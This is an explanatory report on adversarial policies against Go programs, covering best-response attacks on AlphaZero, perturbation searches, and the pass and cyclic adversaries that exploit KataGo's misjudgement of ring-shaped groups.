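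Timbers and colleagues estimate exploitability by training an attacker with much the same methods used to train AlphaZero. They call the procedure ISMCTS-BR, after the kind of tree search it uses.

1. Freeze the player under test. Its replies are then just part of the environment, like the dice in a game of chance, and the attacker has a one-player problem to solve. The optimal solution to that problem is exactly a best response.
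2. Give the attacker a neural network with a policy and a value output, and have it search ahead before each of its moves.
3. On the attacker's own turns within the search, choose moves by a formula like KataGo's. On the other side's turns, ask the frozen player's policy what it would do.
4. Evaluate new positions with the attacker's own value network, and choose a move from the visit counts, as KataGo does.
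5. After the game, train the attacker's network as in self-play, then play again.

In ordinary self-play, the search uses the program's own networks to predict the opponent's moves. The attacker's search instead uses the frozen player it will face, so the attacker can plan for replies that a good player would never make. In games with hidden information, the attacker also draws a possible set of hidden cards before each pass of the search, with probabilities calculated from how the frozen player would have acted with each set. Go has no hidden information, so it doesn't need this step.

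The procedure needs the frozen player's policy or an approximation of it. If the player is slow to run or outputs only its chosen move, the attacker can train an imitation and search against that. A poor imitation makes the attacker weaker, but the attacker's results against the real player are still a valid lower bound.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in cases where the exact best response was known. They compared the trained attacker's score with the exact best response's score against players that move at random and players produced by ten rounds of CFR+.

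| Game | Share of the exact score, random player | Share of the exact score, CFR+ player |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | – |
| Goofspiel, a card-bidding game, with 4 to 6 cards | 95–97% | 96–99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, a pursuit game, on four small maps | 96–99% | 95–99.9% |
| Connect Four | 100% | – |

These are good approximations, though the games are far smaller than Go. In larger games, Timbers and colleagues had to assume that a best response always beats a random player. On that assumption, their attacker reached 100% of the possible score against a random player in Go but only 90% in chess. A method that misses a tenth of the possible score against random moves may miss much more against a strong player, whose weaknesses are harder to find.

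### The attack on AlphaZero in Go

For the main test in Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero that differ in how the value network learns. The original learns to predict the final result of the game, while the modified version learns from the program's own estimate 25 steps later. Both versions searched with 800 simulations per move when they played the attacker. Inside its own search, the attacker predicted their moves from the policy network alone, which took much less computation. The attacker trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth of the usual number for AlphaZero, with about 128 specialised chips playing the games.

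In direct games, the original version won 23% against the modified one, a gap of 207 Elo points. The attacker won about 20% of its games against the original version and about 40% against the modified one. A developer who went by direct games would therefore choose the version that did worse against the attacker. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the original is less exploitable. Strictly, though, neither of the attacker's win rates shows any exploitability, because both are below 50%. The comparison also covers only one attacker on one budget, and a different attacker might reverse it.

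The attacker did much better when the victim's strength increased in stages. Timbers and colleagues first trained it against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, which amounts to no search, and then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. An attacker that loses every game gets little indication of which moves were useful, so it helps to learn to beat the bare network before facing stronger versions. The text of their paper gives a single result for this schedule, a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the paper's graph, give separate figures of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations.

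The 65% is the figure to compare with the earlier 20% and 40%, because all three are for 800 simulations. It implies an exploitability of at least 0.3 if the attacker played both colours equally often. An evaluator who had stopped after the direct attempts would have had no positive lower bound and might have taken the losses as a sign of robustness.

The victim's strength is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with 800 simulations, the victim played at least at the level of a top-200 professional, and possibly better than any human. It was also a private replica of AlphaZero that outside researchers could not run. KataGo is public, and later attacks on it succeeded at settings that left no doubt about its strength.

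### Searching for positions instead of opponents

Researchers can also find a program's mistakes without training an opponent. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from recorded games, added one or two pointless stones, and looked for cases where the program then chose a terrible move. Researchers had used the same idea against image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Any change to a Go board is visible, so Lan and colleagues instead required that the added stones not affect who is winning.

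The search starts from a position in which the tested program is to move and inserts two moves, one for each side. These are either two stones or a stone and a pass. It is then the program's turn again. KataGo with 800 simulations per move acts as the examiner. A stone counts as meaningless if it changes the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with a pass. Most such stones lie inside territory that one side already controls, so the search considers only stones placed there.

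The attack on the program's choice of move succeeds if the program chose a good move before the stones were added and afterwards chooses one that, according to the examiner, lowers its chance of winning by at least 0.5. The original move must still be good after the stones are added, and the new move must be bad in both positions. The added stones could also mislead the examiner, so it receives the original move as a hint.

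A game has about 600,000 such altered positions on average, too many to examine with 800 simulations each. Lan and colleagues avoid most of this work with a simple inequality, which is easiest to see when the target is the program's estimate of its winning chances. Write *v* for the tested program's estimate, *V* for the examiner's, *s* for the original position and *s′* for the altered one. A successful attack needs *v(s′)* to differ from *V(s′)* by at least 0.5, while *V(s′)* differs from *V(s)* by at most 0.1. It follows that

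$$|v(s')-V(s)|\ge 0.5-0.1=0.4.$$

The examiner has already calculated *V(s)*, so checking this condition takes only one quick evaluation by the tested program. The check rules out more than 99% of the altered positions, and the full search is usually over 100 times faster than examining every one.

The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the search found at least one position that made KataGo choose a losing move.

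| KataGo's simulations per move | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A game counts toward these percentages if even one position among hundreds of thousands is bad, so they do not measure how often KataGo goes wrong. More search clearly helps, and the test stops at 50 simulations, fewer than the roughly 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman.

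Lan and colleagues confirmed that the mistakes were real by showing 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateurs. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the cases, and accepted the rest after some discussion. They recognised all of the program's new moves as losing mistakes when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search, because the remaining errors were subtler. In one example, KataGo with 50 simulations saved four of its own stones instead of killing a much larger white group.

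Part of the explanation is that the network takes the most recent moves as input along with the board, and gives the last move too much weight. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over two different orders of the same moves, the attack's success rate against the network without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. The two moves were added when it was the program's turn, so its recent history includes a pass or a pointless stone that it did not choose. They add that an attacker who could dictate the program's moves would have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Their own attackers play by the ordinary rules, so every losing position arises from moves that the victim chose.

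A blunder in a position that no opponent can bring about loses the program no games, so the altered positions do not provide a lower bound on exploitability. They are still useful for finding a network's errors and producing training data to correct them, and finding these positions takes much less computation than training an opponent. Lan and colleagues accept that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found, and suggest training an agent against one particular program to do so. In their view, the first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained did not solve the problem, because its wins depended on counting dead stones that people would normally remove before scoring. The later adversary wins by capturing a large group, so its wins do not depend on whether dead stones are removed.

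## Training an opponent to beat a fixed KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, which they call the pass adversary, that won almost every game against KataGo's network without search by getting it to pass too early. Go players objected that these wins depended on a scoring technicality. The researchers then blocked that way of winning and trained again, producing the cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo by capturing a large ring-shaped group. They added this result in the 2023 version of the paper. They don't consider their method a major conceptual advance on that of Timbers and colleagues, and find the results striking largely because the attack is so simple.

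### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues modified KataGo's self-play code to train an adversary against a fixed opponent, and call the new procedure victim-play.

1. Freeze a version of KataGo as the victim, and give the adversary a small neural network with random weights.
2. Have the two play each other, with the adversary searching 600 visits per move.
3. Train the adversary's network on these games, but only on the positions in which it was the adversary's turn.
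4. When the adversary wins often enough, replace the victim with a stronger one and continue.

Self-play can train on every move of a game because the program made all of them. In victim-play, half of the moves are KataGo's, and training on those would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary from random weights partly because an attacker with gray-box access cannot see KataGo's weights and so cannot copy them. They also wanted the adversary to explore. A copy of KataGo would already play well, and further training might only make it slightly stronger at ordinary Go.

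The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, while the strongest victim's has 40 wider blocks. In the researchers' measurements, the adversary's network used about 1/48 as much arithmetic as the victim's to evaluate one position.

An adversary with random weights loses practically every game to KataGo, so it can learn almost nothing from the results alone. KataGo's training code also trains it to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game and where the opponent will move next. These vary from one lost game to another, so the adversary can learn about Go even while losing.

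### Looking ahead against a known opponent

In its search, the adversary predicts the victim's moves with the victim's network instead of its own, like the attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained. Wang and colleagues call their version of this search adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS).

On its own turns within the tree, the adversary still takes the move *c* with the highest value of a formula like KataGo's:

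$$V_A(c)+\alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_A}}{1+N_A(c)}.$$

*P(c)* is the probability the adversary's policy network assigns to the move. *N<sub>A</sub>(c)* is the number of positions after that move in the tree where it is the adversary's turn or the game is over, and *V<sub>A</sub>(c)* is the average estimate over those positions. *N<sub>A</sub>* is the sum of *N<sub>A</sub>(c)* over all available moves, and α is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The averages exclude positions where it is KataGo's turn, which fits the training, because the adversary's network never learns from those positions.

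On KataGo's turns, the basic version of the search, A-MCTS-S, draws a move at random with the probabilities that KataGo's policy network assigns, rather than looking for the best reply.

To see the difference, suppose the adversary is considering a terrible move. One reply punishes it and leaves the adversary a 2% chance of winning, while every other reply leaves it a 97% chance. An ordinary search that recognised the punishing reply would spend most of its playouts there and rate the move at little more than 2%. But if KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of only 5%, A-MCTS-S rates the move at about

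$$0.05\times0.02+0.95\times0.97\approx0.92.$$

The adversary will therefore play the terrible move against KataGo, although most people would punish it.

Sampling from the policy network models KataGo without search very well. With search, KataGo often chooses better moves than its policy network would, so A-MCTS-S underestimates KataGo's strength. Wang and colleagues describe three alternatives.

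| Variant | Prediction of KataGo's move | Cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Sample from KataGo's policy network | One evaluation by KataGo's network per position | Ignores KataGo's search |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Average the policy over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does, then sample | Up to 8 times the cost of simulating KataGo in A-MCTS-S | Ignores KataGo's search |
| A-MCTS-R | Run a new KataGo search at each of its turns in the tree | Multiplied by the number of visits in KataGo's search | Usually too expensive |
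| A-MCTS-VM | Sample from a copy of KataGo's network retrained to predict its moves against the adversary | As for A-MCTS-S, plus the retraining | Needs KataGo's weights; proposed without results |

Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, an adversary that searches 600 positions with A-MCTS-R could need about 2.5 million evaluations (600 × 4,096) for a single move. It could still predict KataGo's move wrongly, because KataGo's search and choice of move are partly random. Wang and colleagues therefore trained both adversaries with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R mainly to test how much a better model of the victim would help.

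### The curriculum

Wang and colleagues trained each adversary on a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong victims. Timbers and colleagues had increased only the victim's search. Wang and colleagues could also start with weaker networks, because KataGo's developers have published checkpoints, which are networks from its whole training history.

The pass adversary trained against six checkpoints, all playing without search. It began with number 127, the strongest of KataGo's 20-block networks, and ended with number 505, the network whose rating is discussed in earlier sections. It moved to the next checkpoint whenever it was winning more than half of its games.

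The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. It started with checkpoint 39, a network the same size as the adversary's, and reached checkpoint 505 after ten changes of victim. From then on, the victim network stayed the same and its search increased from 2 visits to 4, 8 and eventually 131,072. For these later stages, Wang and colleagues raised the required win rate to 75%.

### An exploit or a stronger player

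Wang and colleagues use two tests to decide whether an adversary exploits KataGo or simply plays better Go. The adversary must need much less training than KataGo did, and it must beat KataGo but lose to an amateur whom KataGo beats. The first test is not enough by itself, since KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation by learning more efficiently. The second test rules out the possibility that the adversary is simply better at Go, because a better player than KataGo would not lose to amateurs.

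The amateur in the cycle was at first one of the researchers, Tony Wang, whom the paper describes as a novice. FAR AI, the research organisation that hosts the project's website, lists two games on its *Human games* page in which Wang beat the pass adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points on a board of 361 points. He also beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

Four games are a small sample, but Wang and colleagues also let the public play the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level.

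The adversaries were at a disadvantage in all these games because they used KataGo's policy network to predict people's moves. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a good model of human play would not have helped much, because the adversaries often do badly even against other versions of KataGo. For example, as the pass adversary learned to beat later networks, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell from over 90% to about 22%. Checkpoint 127 is weaker than those networks, so a program that was getting better at Go in general should have beaten it more often.

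### The pass attack

The pass adversary surrounds one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board, but places a few easily captured stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passes without capturing them, and the adversary passes too, ending the game. Under Tromp and Taylor's rules, the adversary then scores its corner, while most of the empty points in KataGo's much larger area count for neither player.

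The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against checkpoint 505 playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. KataGo's took at least 15,881 days, so the adversary used at most 0.13% as much computation. The adversary learned from about 92,000 games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo.

Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move on the board, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points. But a single pass would make it lose by an average of 86 points.

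The adversary's network predicted the final score to within about 2 points, while KataGo's was typically wrong by over 220. A much smaller network can therefore evaluate these positions accurately if it trains on them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's estimates are poor because these games differ greatly from the ones it played against itself.

Some of KataGo's networks lose to much cruder opponents. Without search, checkpoint 127 lost every game against both a program that placed stones at random and one that played random moves as close to the edge as it could. The edge program also won 45% of its games as White against checkpoint 505. The crude programs usually beat that checkpoint because of komi and hardly ever won as Black, while the pass adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. With as few as 4 visits, KataGo handled all the crude attacks well.

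The 2022 results are less clear about how much search KataGo needs to resist the pass adversary. Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of actual matches, and the adversary did much worse.

| KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate, 2022 | Adversary's win rate, repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 8 | – | 15.3% with A-MCTS-S, 87.8% with A-MCTS-R |
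| 16 | – | 8% with A-MCTS-R |
| 32 | 80% with A-MCTS-S, over 99% with A-MCTS-R | No effective attack |
| 64 | 54% with A-MCTS-S, 49% with A-MCTS-R | No effective attack |

The original claim that the adversary could beat a nearly superhuman KataGo more than half the time was based on the 54% win rate. The repeated tests do not support that claim. The attack still works at 8 visits if the adversary models KataGo's search, but at that setting KataGo is much weaker than the best human players.

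### The dispute over scoring

In a Go forum thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), one player dismissed the pass attack as "just winning on some technicality". On Reddit, ThatSpysASpy pointed out that ordinary scoring removes dead stones, so KataGo's area would count as its territory, and assumed that KataGo had learned under ordinary human rules. The objection is correct about human scoring, since two people who reached these final positions would agree that KataGo had won.

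But KataGo was not playing under those rules. Its network takes the rules as part of its input, and it trained under many combinations of them. Wang and colleagues tested it under KataGo's version of Tromp and Taylor's rules, which was at least as common in training as any other combination. Wu estimated that this version made up a few percent of the training games, or perhaps 10% to 20% including variants that differ only in irrelevant details. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, implied a larger share when he wrote in a Reddit reply that KataGo had trained primarily under Tromp and Taylor's rules.

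The tests used the same relaxed rule as KataGo's training, which removes enemy stones from provably safe regions. The rule does not apply to the sample games because KataGo had not yet made its area provably safe. Some critics thought the rule explained the losses, but one of them, a Go player in the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, withdrew the objection after looking up the definition.

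KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass sooner, because people find it annoying to continue a game that is already decided. Wang and colleagues turned these settings off.

The effect of search is further evidence that a misunderstanding about the rules does not explain KataGo's passing. With more search, KataGo stops passing, because the search checks the result if both players pass and finds that KataGo loses. If KataGo were playing to win under human scoring, more search would give it no reason to stop.

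Other criticisms remain reasonable. A participant in the same discussion argued that KataGo's training could have taught its network about these positions, but that they may be too rare for it to have learned. On this view, the network suggests moves for the search to check, so a mistake that the search corrects is not a serious fault. Another participant reported that KataGo's creator could not get it to make the losing pass with even a tiny amount of search. The repeated tests at 8 visits suggest that a tiny amount of search does not always prevent the pass against an adversary with a good model of KataGo, but that a modest amount does.

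Gleave accepted that people might see the attack as "a little contrived", but wanted to know why self-play had not found and corrected the weakness. The pass attack is good evidence of a blind spot in the network, but it reveals little about KataGo as people normally use it, with much more search and with both players agreeing on which stones are dead.

### A rule against passing

Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick by changing KataGo so that it can pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own provably safe territory. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory, because a program that cannot pass might otherwise fill in its own eyes and lose safe stones.

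The pass adversary lost all 1,600 games against the modified KataGo, which confirms that it had been winning because of the early pass. *Adversarial policies in Go* introduced the rule to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the same exploit.

The passing defence makes games continue long after they are decided, and it relies on facts about Go that a person had to write into the program. It also introduces a weakness in seki, a standoff in which whichever side plays first loses its stones. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the modified KataGo has to play into the standoff and loses by 25.5 points.

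Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another adversary, initialising its network from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. It consistently set up such standoffs and beat the modified KataGo, but lost to the original. Its wins therefore showed only that the defence was flawed. To make sure the cyclic adversary had not found a similar flaw, they tested it against KataGo with and without the defence.

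### Results of the cyclic adversary

The table gives the cyclic adversary's results against checkpoint 505. The adversary used A-MCTS-S with 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing defence | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
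| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary did slightly better when KataGo played without the passing defence than with it, so its wins do not depend on a flaw in the defence. They do not depend on the scoring rules either, because the adversary captures KataGo's stones before the game ends.

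Most games end with a large margin, whichever side wins. In the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go* against KataGo with 10 million visits, the adversary wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. Wang and colleagues explain that the adversary either captures a very large group or gives up almost the whole board in a failed attempt to do so.

Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more than 600 may have made it worse. It also beat KataGo at 10 million visits while searching less than a ten-thousandth as much. This suggests that its strategy depends on what its network has learned about KataGo rather than on calculating further ahead.

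The training took 2,223 V100 days, or about 14% of the computation used for KataGo. Earlier versions of the adversary were already successful.

| Adversary's training, in V100 days | Share of KataGo's training computation | Win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the passing defence |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

These percentages may be slightly too high, because the figure for KataGo's training is a lower bound. They also include the compute used to run KataGo as the opponent. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo played, but the games late in the curriculum took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so much.

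An evaluator who stopped training the adversary at 220 million steps might have wrongly concluded that 4,096 visits of search were enough to protect KataGo. Training lasted 545 million steps, and a Go expert on the team reviewed games from different stages. At about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating checkpoint 505 without search, but it won almost no games against the same network with 4,096 visits. It started to win consistently against victims with more search only towards the end of training.

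### What the decline with search shows

The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 82% at 1 million and 72% at 10 million. Chance could easily explain the difference between the last two, each based on 50 games, but not the whole decline. To finish games in a reasonable time, KataGo ran on 10 processor threads for 1 million visits and 1,024 for 10 million. Using more threads for the same number of visits tends to make KataGo weaker, so the decline might have been steeper with fewer threads.

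Searching more is still not a practical defence. Even with 10 million visits, KataGo lost most of its games to a program of novice strength, and a search that size takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. For comparison, ELF used only 80,000 visits when it beat four top professionals.

A fall in the adversary's win rate also does not prove that KataGo judges the dangerous positions better. Wang and colleagues give three other possible reasons. The adversary's model of KataGo becomes less accurate, because A-MCTS-S ignores KataGo's search. KataGo's play becomes less like anything the adversary met in training, which stopped at 131,072 visits. KataGo might also form fewer ring-shaped groups without being better at recognising when one is in danger.

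A-MCTS-S++'s inaccurate model of KataGo accounts for some of the adversary's losses. An earlier version of the adversary, trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits, won less often with A-MCTS-S++ as KataGo's search increased. The same network won all its test games with A-MCTS-R, which simulates KataGo's search.

The 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits provide similar evidence. The adversary lost nine, and a Go expert found that in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search. It found the right move in two of the positions with 10 simulated visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. If it had gone on to win those games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. KataGo at 1 million visits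 is therefore probably easier to exploit than the measured win rate suggests.

To test KataGo's judgement directly, the researchers took ten games that it had lost to the earlier adversary while using 1,600 visits. An expert picked the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and the researchers gave KataGo more visits at that position.

| KataGo's visits | Positions, out of 10, in which it preferred a winning move |
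|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

This test involves neither the adversary's prediction of KataGo nor KataGo's tendency to form rings, so the improvement is good evidence that search corrects some of the mistakes. The sample is small because an expert had to analyse each position by hand.

These positions came from an adversary that had trained against KataGo with little search. The fully trained adversary sets traps that are harder to see in advance. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits with 25 wins by the earlier adversary at 1,600 visits, and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture of its group. The average was 8.4 moves for the fully trained adversary and 6.4 for the earlier one, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger in time.

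Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games that it had lost to the fully trained adversary while using 1 million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. They gave it 1 billion visits for a single move, about a hundred times the search they consider typical of tournaments between programs, and it chose a losing move in all five positions.

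## How KataGo loses, and who else can beat it this way

People can often see the danger that KataGo misses in its games against the cyclic adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team that trained the adversary, annotated one of its wins for the project's website. According to *Game analysis*, even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the moves that would have saved KataGo.

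### One game, phase by phase

In this game KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and the passing defence. The adversary, trained slightly less than the final version, plays White with 600 visits. It starts with weak moves, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player would also have a large advantage in Black's position.

At move 20 the adversary starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. This group is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary plays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and leaves the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it leaves many moves there unanswered.

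At move 74 the adversary begins to use a small group of its white stones that are apparently dead. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's black stones link up into a closed ring around the group, and the adversary gradually surrounds that ring with more white stones.

The ring does not have two eyes. KataGo could still save it by capturing some of the white stones or by connecting it to another black group. Otherwise the adversary can capture the ring by filling its liberties.

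At move 189, KataGo has its last chance to save the ring with a simple move, which would win the game by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

The ring is essential to the final version of the attack. Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary on smaller boards, and it won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it sets up a ring. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in each it had formed a ring or was one stone short of one. In four of these games the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but made a mistake. In the other six KataGo broke out of the enclosure, but its moves would also make sense for a player finishing off a won game, so they are weak evidence that it detected the threat.

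Earlier in its training, after about 220 million steps, the adversary used a less specific attack. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo often lost by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group. The target was sometimes a ring, but usually not. KataGo could resist this attack with more search, probably because the capture came too soon after the mistake. KataGo's network therefore has some trouble with the liberties of large groups in general. Rings became the adversary's main target from about 270 million steps, and late in training it learned to set traps with a longer delay between the mistake and the capture.

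### KataGo's estimate of its chances

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured the error of each estimate as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. An estimate of 50% has an error of 0.69 whoever wins, while an estimate of 99% for the eventual loser has an error of 4.6. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's average error was above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

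Some games are less steady. *Game analysis* gives KataGo's estimates for one that it lost by 140.5 points, playing White with 4,096 visits.

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |
| 273 | The adversary captures the ring |

These swings happened during a ko, where the players could capture and recapture single stones forever if the rules did not make them play elsewhere in between. The moves elsewhere delay the capture of the ring, which may explain why KataGo's search found that capture on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's estimates usually change more slowly and are less confident.

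KataGo's confidence therefore does not signal this kind of loss in advance. Someone who monitored only its estimates would usually notice the problem too late to save the ring.

### Positions that differ by one or two stones

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself misleads KataGo by making pairs of almost identical positions. In most pairs, changing one or two stones breaks or opens the ring but hardly affects anything else. The same player is ahead, the best next moves are the same, and each group is as safe as before. A good player would evaluate both positions the same way, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluate them very differently, which is strong evidence that the ring shape matters.

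The researchers then looked for where in the network the difference arises. Each layer passes numbers, called activations, to the next. These are arranged in 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The activations for the two positions are still fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differ sharply, two of them across the whole board.

| Pair of positions | Effect of changing the stones | Difference in the two channels at layer 26 |
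|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand, with a doomed ring | Breaks the ring | Strong |
| From a game between a researcher and KataGo, with a doomed ring | Breaks the ring | Strong |
| Based on one of the adversary's games, with a safe ring | Leaves the ring open | Visible but fainter |
| Based on the same game, with the ring already broken | None on the ring | Nothing unusual |

The last pair is a useful control. If the two channels reacted to any small change on the board, they would have reacted there too.

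Wang and colleagues also compared the network they attacked with a later KataGo network that had trained on some ring positions. When both networks evaluated the same ring position, the same two channels in layer 26 stood out. But the networks had already begun to diverge in earlier layers, most clearly from around layer 21, so the channels may reflect an error that starts earlier. These comparisons do not establish that the two channels cause the misjudgement. Altering the channels and checking whether KataGo's evaluation improves would test this more directly.

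### A hypothesis about counting liberties

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested how the error might arise, most fully in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each layer a point on the board combines its own information with that of the points next to it. Information from further away has to travel from neighbour to neighbour. Wu hypothesises that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the connected stones.

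A hypothetical group of 12 stones has three liberties, each touching only one stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from one neighbour and passes the sum to the next, in both directions. If the stones form a line, the totals stop growing once they have travelled from end to end, and each stone gets the correct count of three.

If the stones form a ring, there is no end at which to stop. After 12 steps, each total has gone all the way round and begins to count the same liberties again, and after 36 steps it has gone round three times. A stone with no liberties of its own would then receive a total of nine from each side, giving a count of 18 instead of three. Groups with 18 liberties are rarely in danger, so the group would seem safe when it may be about to die.

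A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder for the network to learn. The simple method gives the right answer for any group without a large ring. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so ordinary training does little to teach the network the harder method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

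Wu's tests support part of this. He took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a ring, although the inner group was still surrounded. KataGo then judged them correctly. With the ring intact, it made the same error whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the inner group.

The blog post questioned whether the hypothesis could fully explain the error, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo handles such liberties well until a large ring is present. His reply makes a convincing case that the ring matters, but the network could misjudge rings for some reason other than counting liberties twice. KataGo also gives its network some liberty counts calculated by ordinary code, but these evidently do not prevent the error.

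Wu says he is more than 70% confident that his explanation is broadly right, but he has not confirmed it by finding this method of counting inside the network. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network is vulnerable too, so it is unclear how much the convolutional design matters.

### Why search often misses the danger

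KataGo's network directs its search, so when the network rates the ring as safe, the search is less likely to examine moves that threaten it.

Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position before the capture. The candidate moves then differ only in their policy probabilities, and KataGo's search formula divides the playouts roughly in proportion to those. If the policy network gives each move in the losing sequence a probability of 20%, the share of playouts that follow the whole sequence is about 0.2 raised to the number of moves, so it falls quickly as the sequence gets longer.

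| Moves before the search finds the capture | Playouts needed, on average, to reach it once |
|---|---|
| 3 | 125 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 8 | 390,625 |

Even 20% may be too high, because KataGo's search predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, and the adversary often plays moves that KataGo would not choose. KataGo also has to reach the capture many times before its estimate drops noticeably, because it averages those results with the estimates of 99% from other playouts. It then has to find a move that saves the ring.

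Wang and colleagues looked at six positions in which the capture was only three moves away from KataGo's mistake. KataGo found the right move in none of them with 5,000 visits, in two with 50,000, and in five with 500,000. In the remaining position, 1 million visits were too few, but 2.5 million were enough. These positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, and the final version's longer traps take even more search to detect.

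KataGo's large lead makes the problem worse. When almost every move appears to win, a move that protects the ring has no visible advantage over one that gains a few points elsewhere. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early KataGo network, by contrast, made many defensive moves when ahead. It survived some of the attacks from the middle of the adversary's training for this reason, although it did not seem to evaluate the danger any better.

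### The same weakness in other programs

If the weakness came from some accident of KataGo's training, we would not expect the adversary to beat other programs. Wang and colleagues tested it, without retraining, against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At these settings, both programs win most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its model of them was inaccurate.

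| Opponent | Adversary's wins | Win rate | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 3–12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1–8% |

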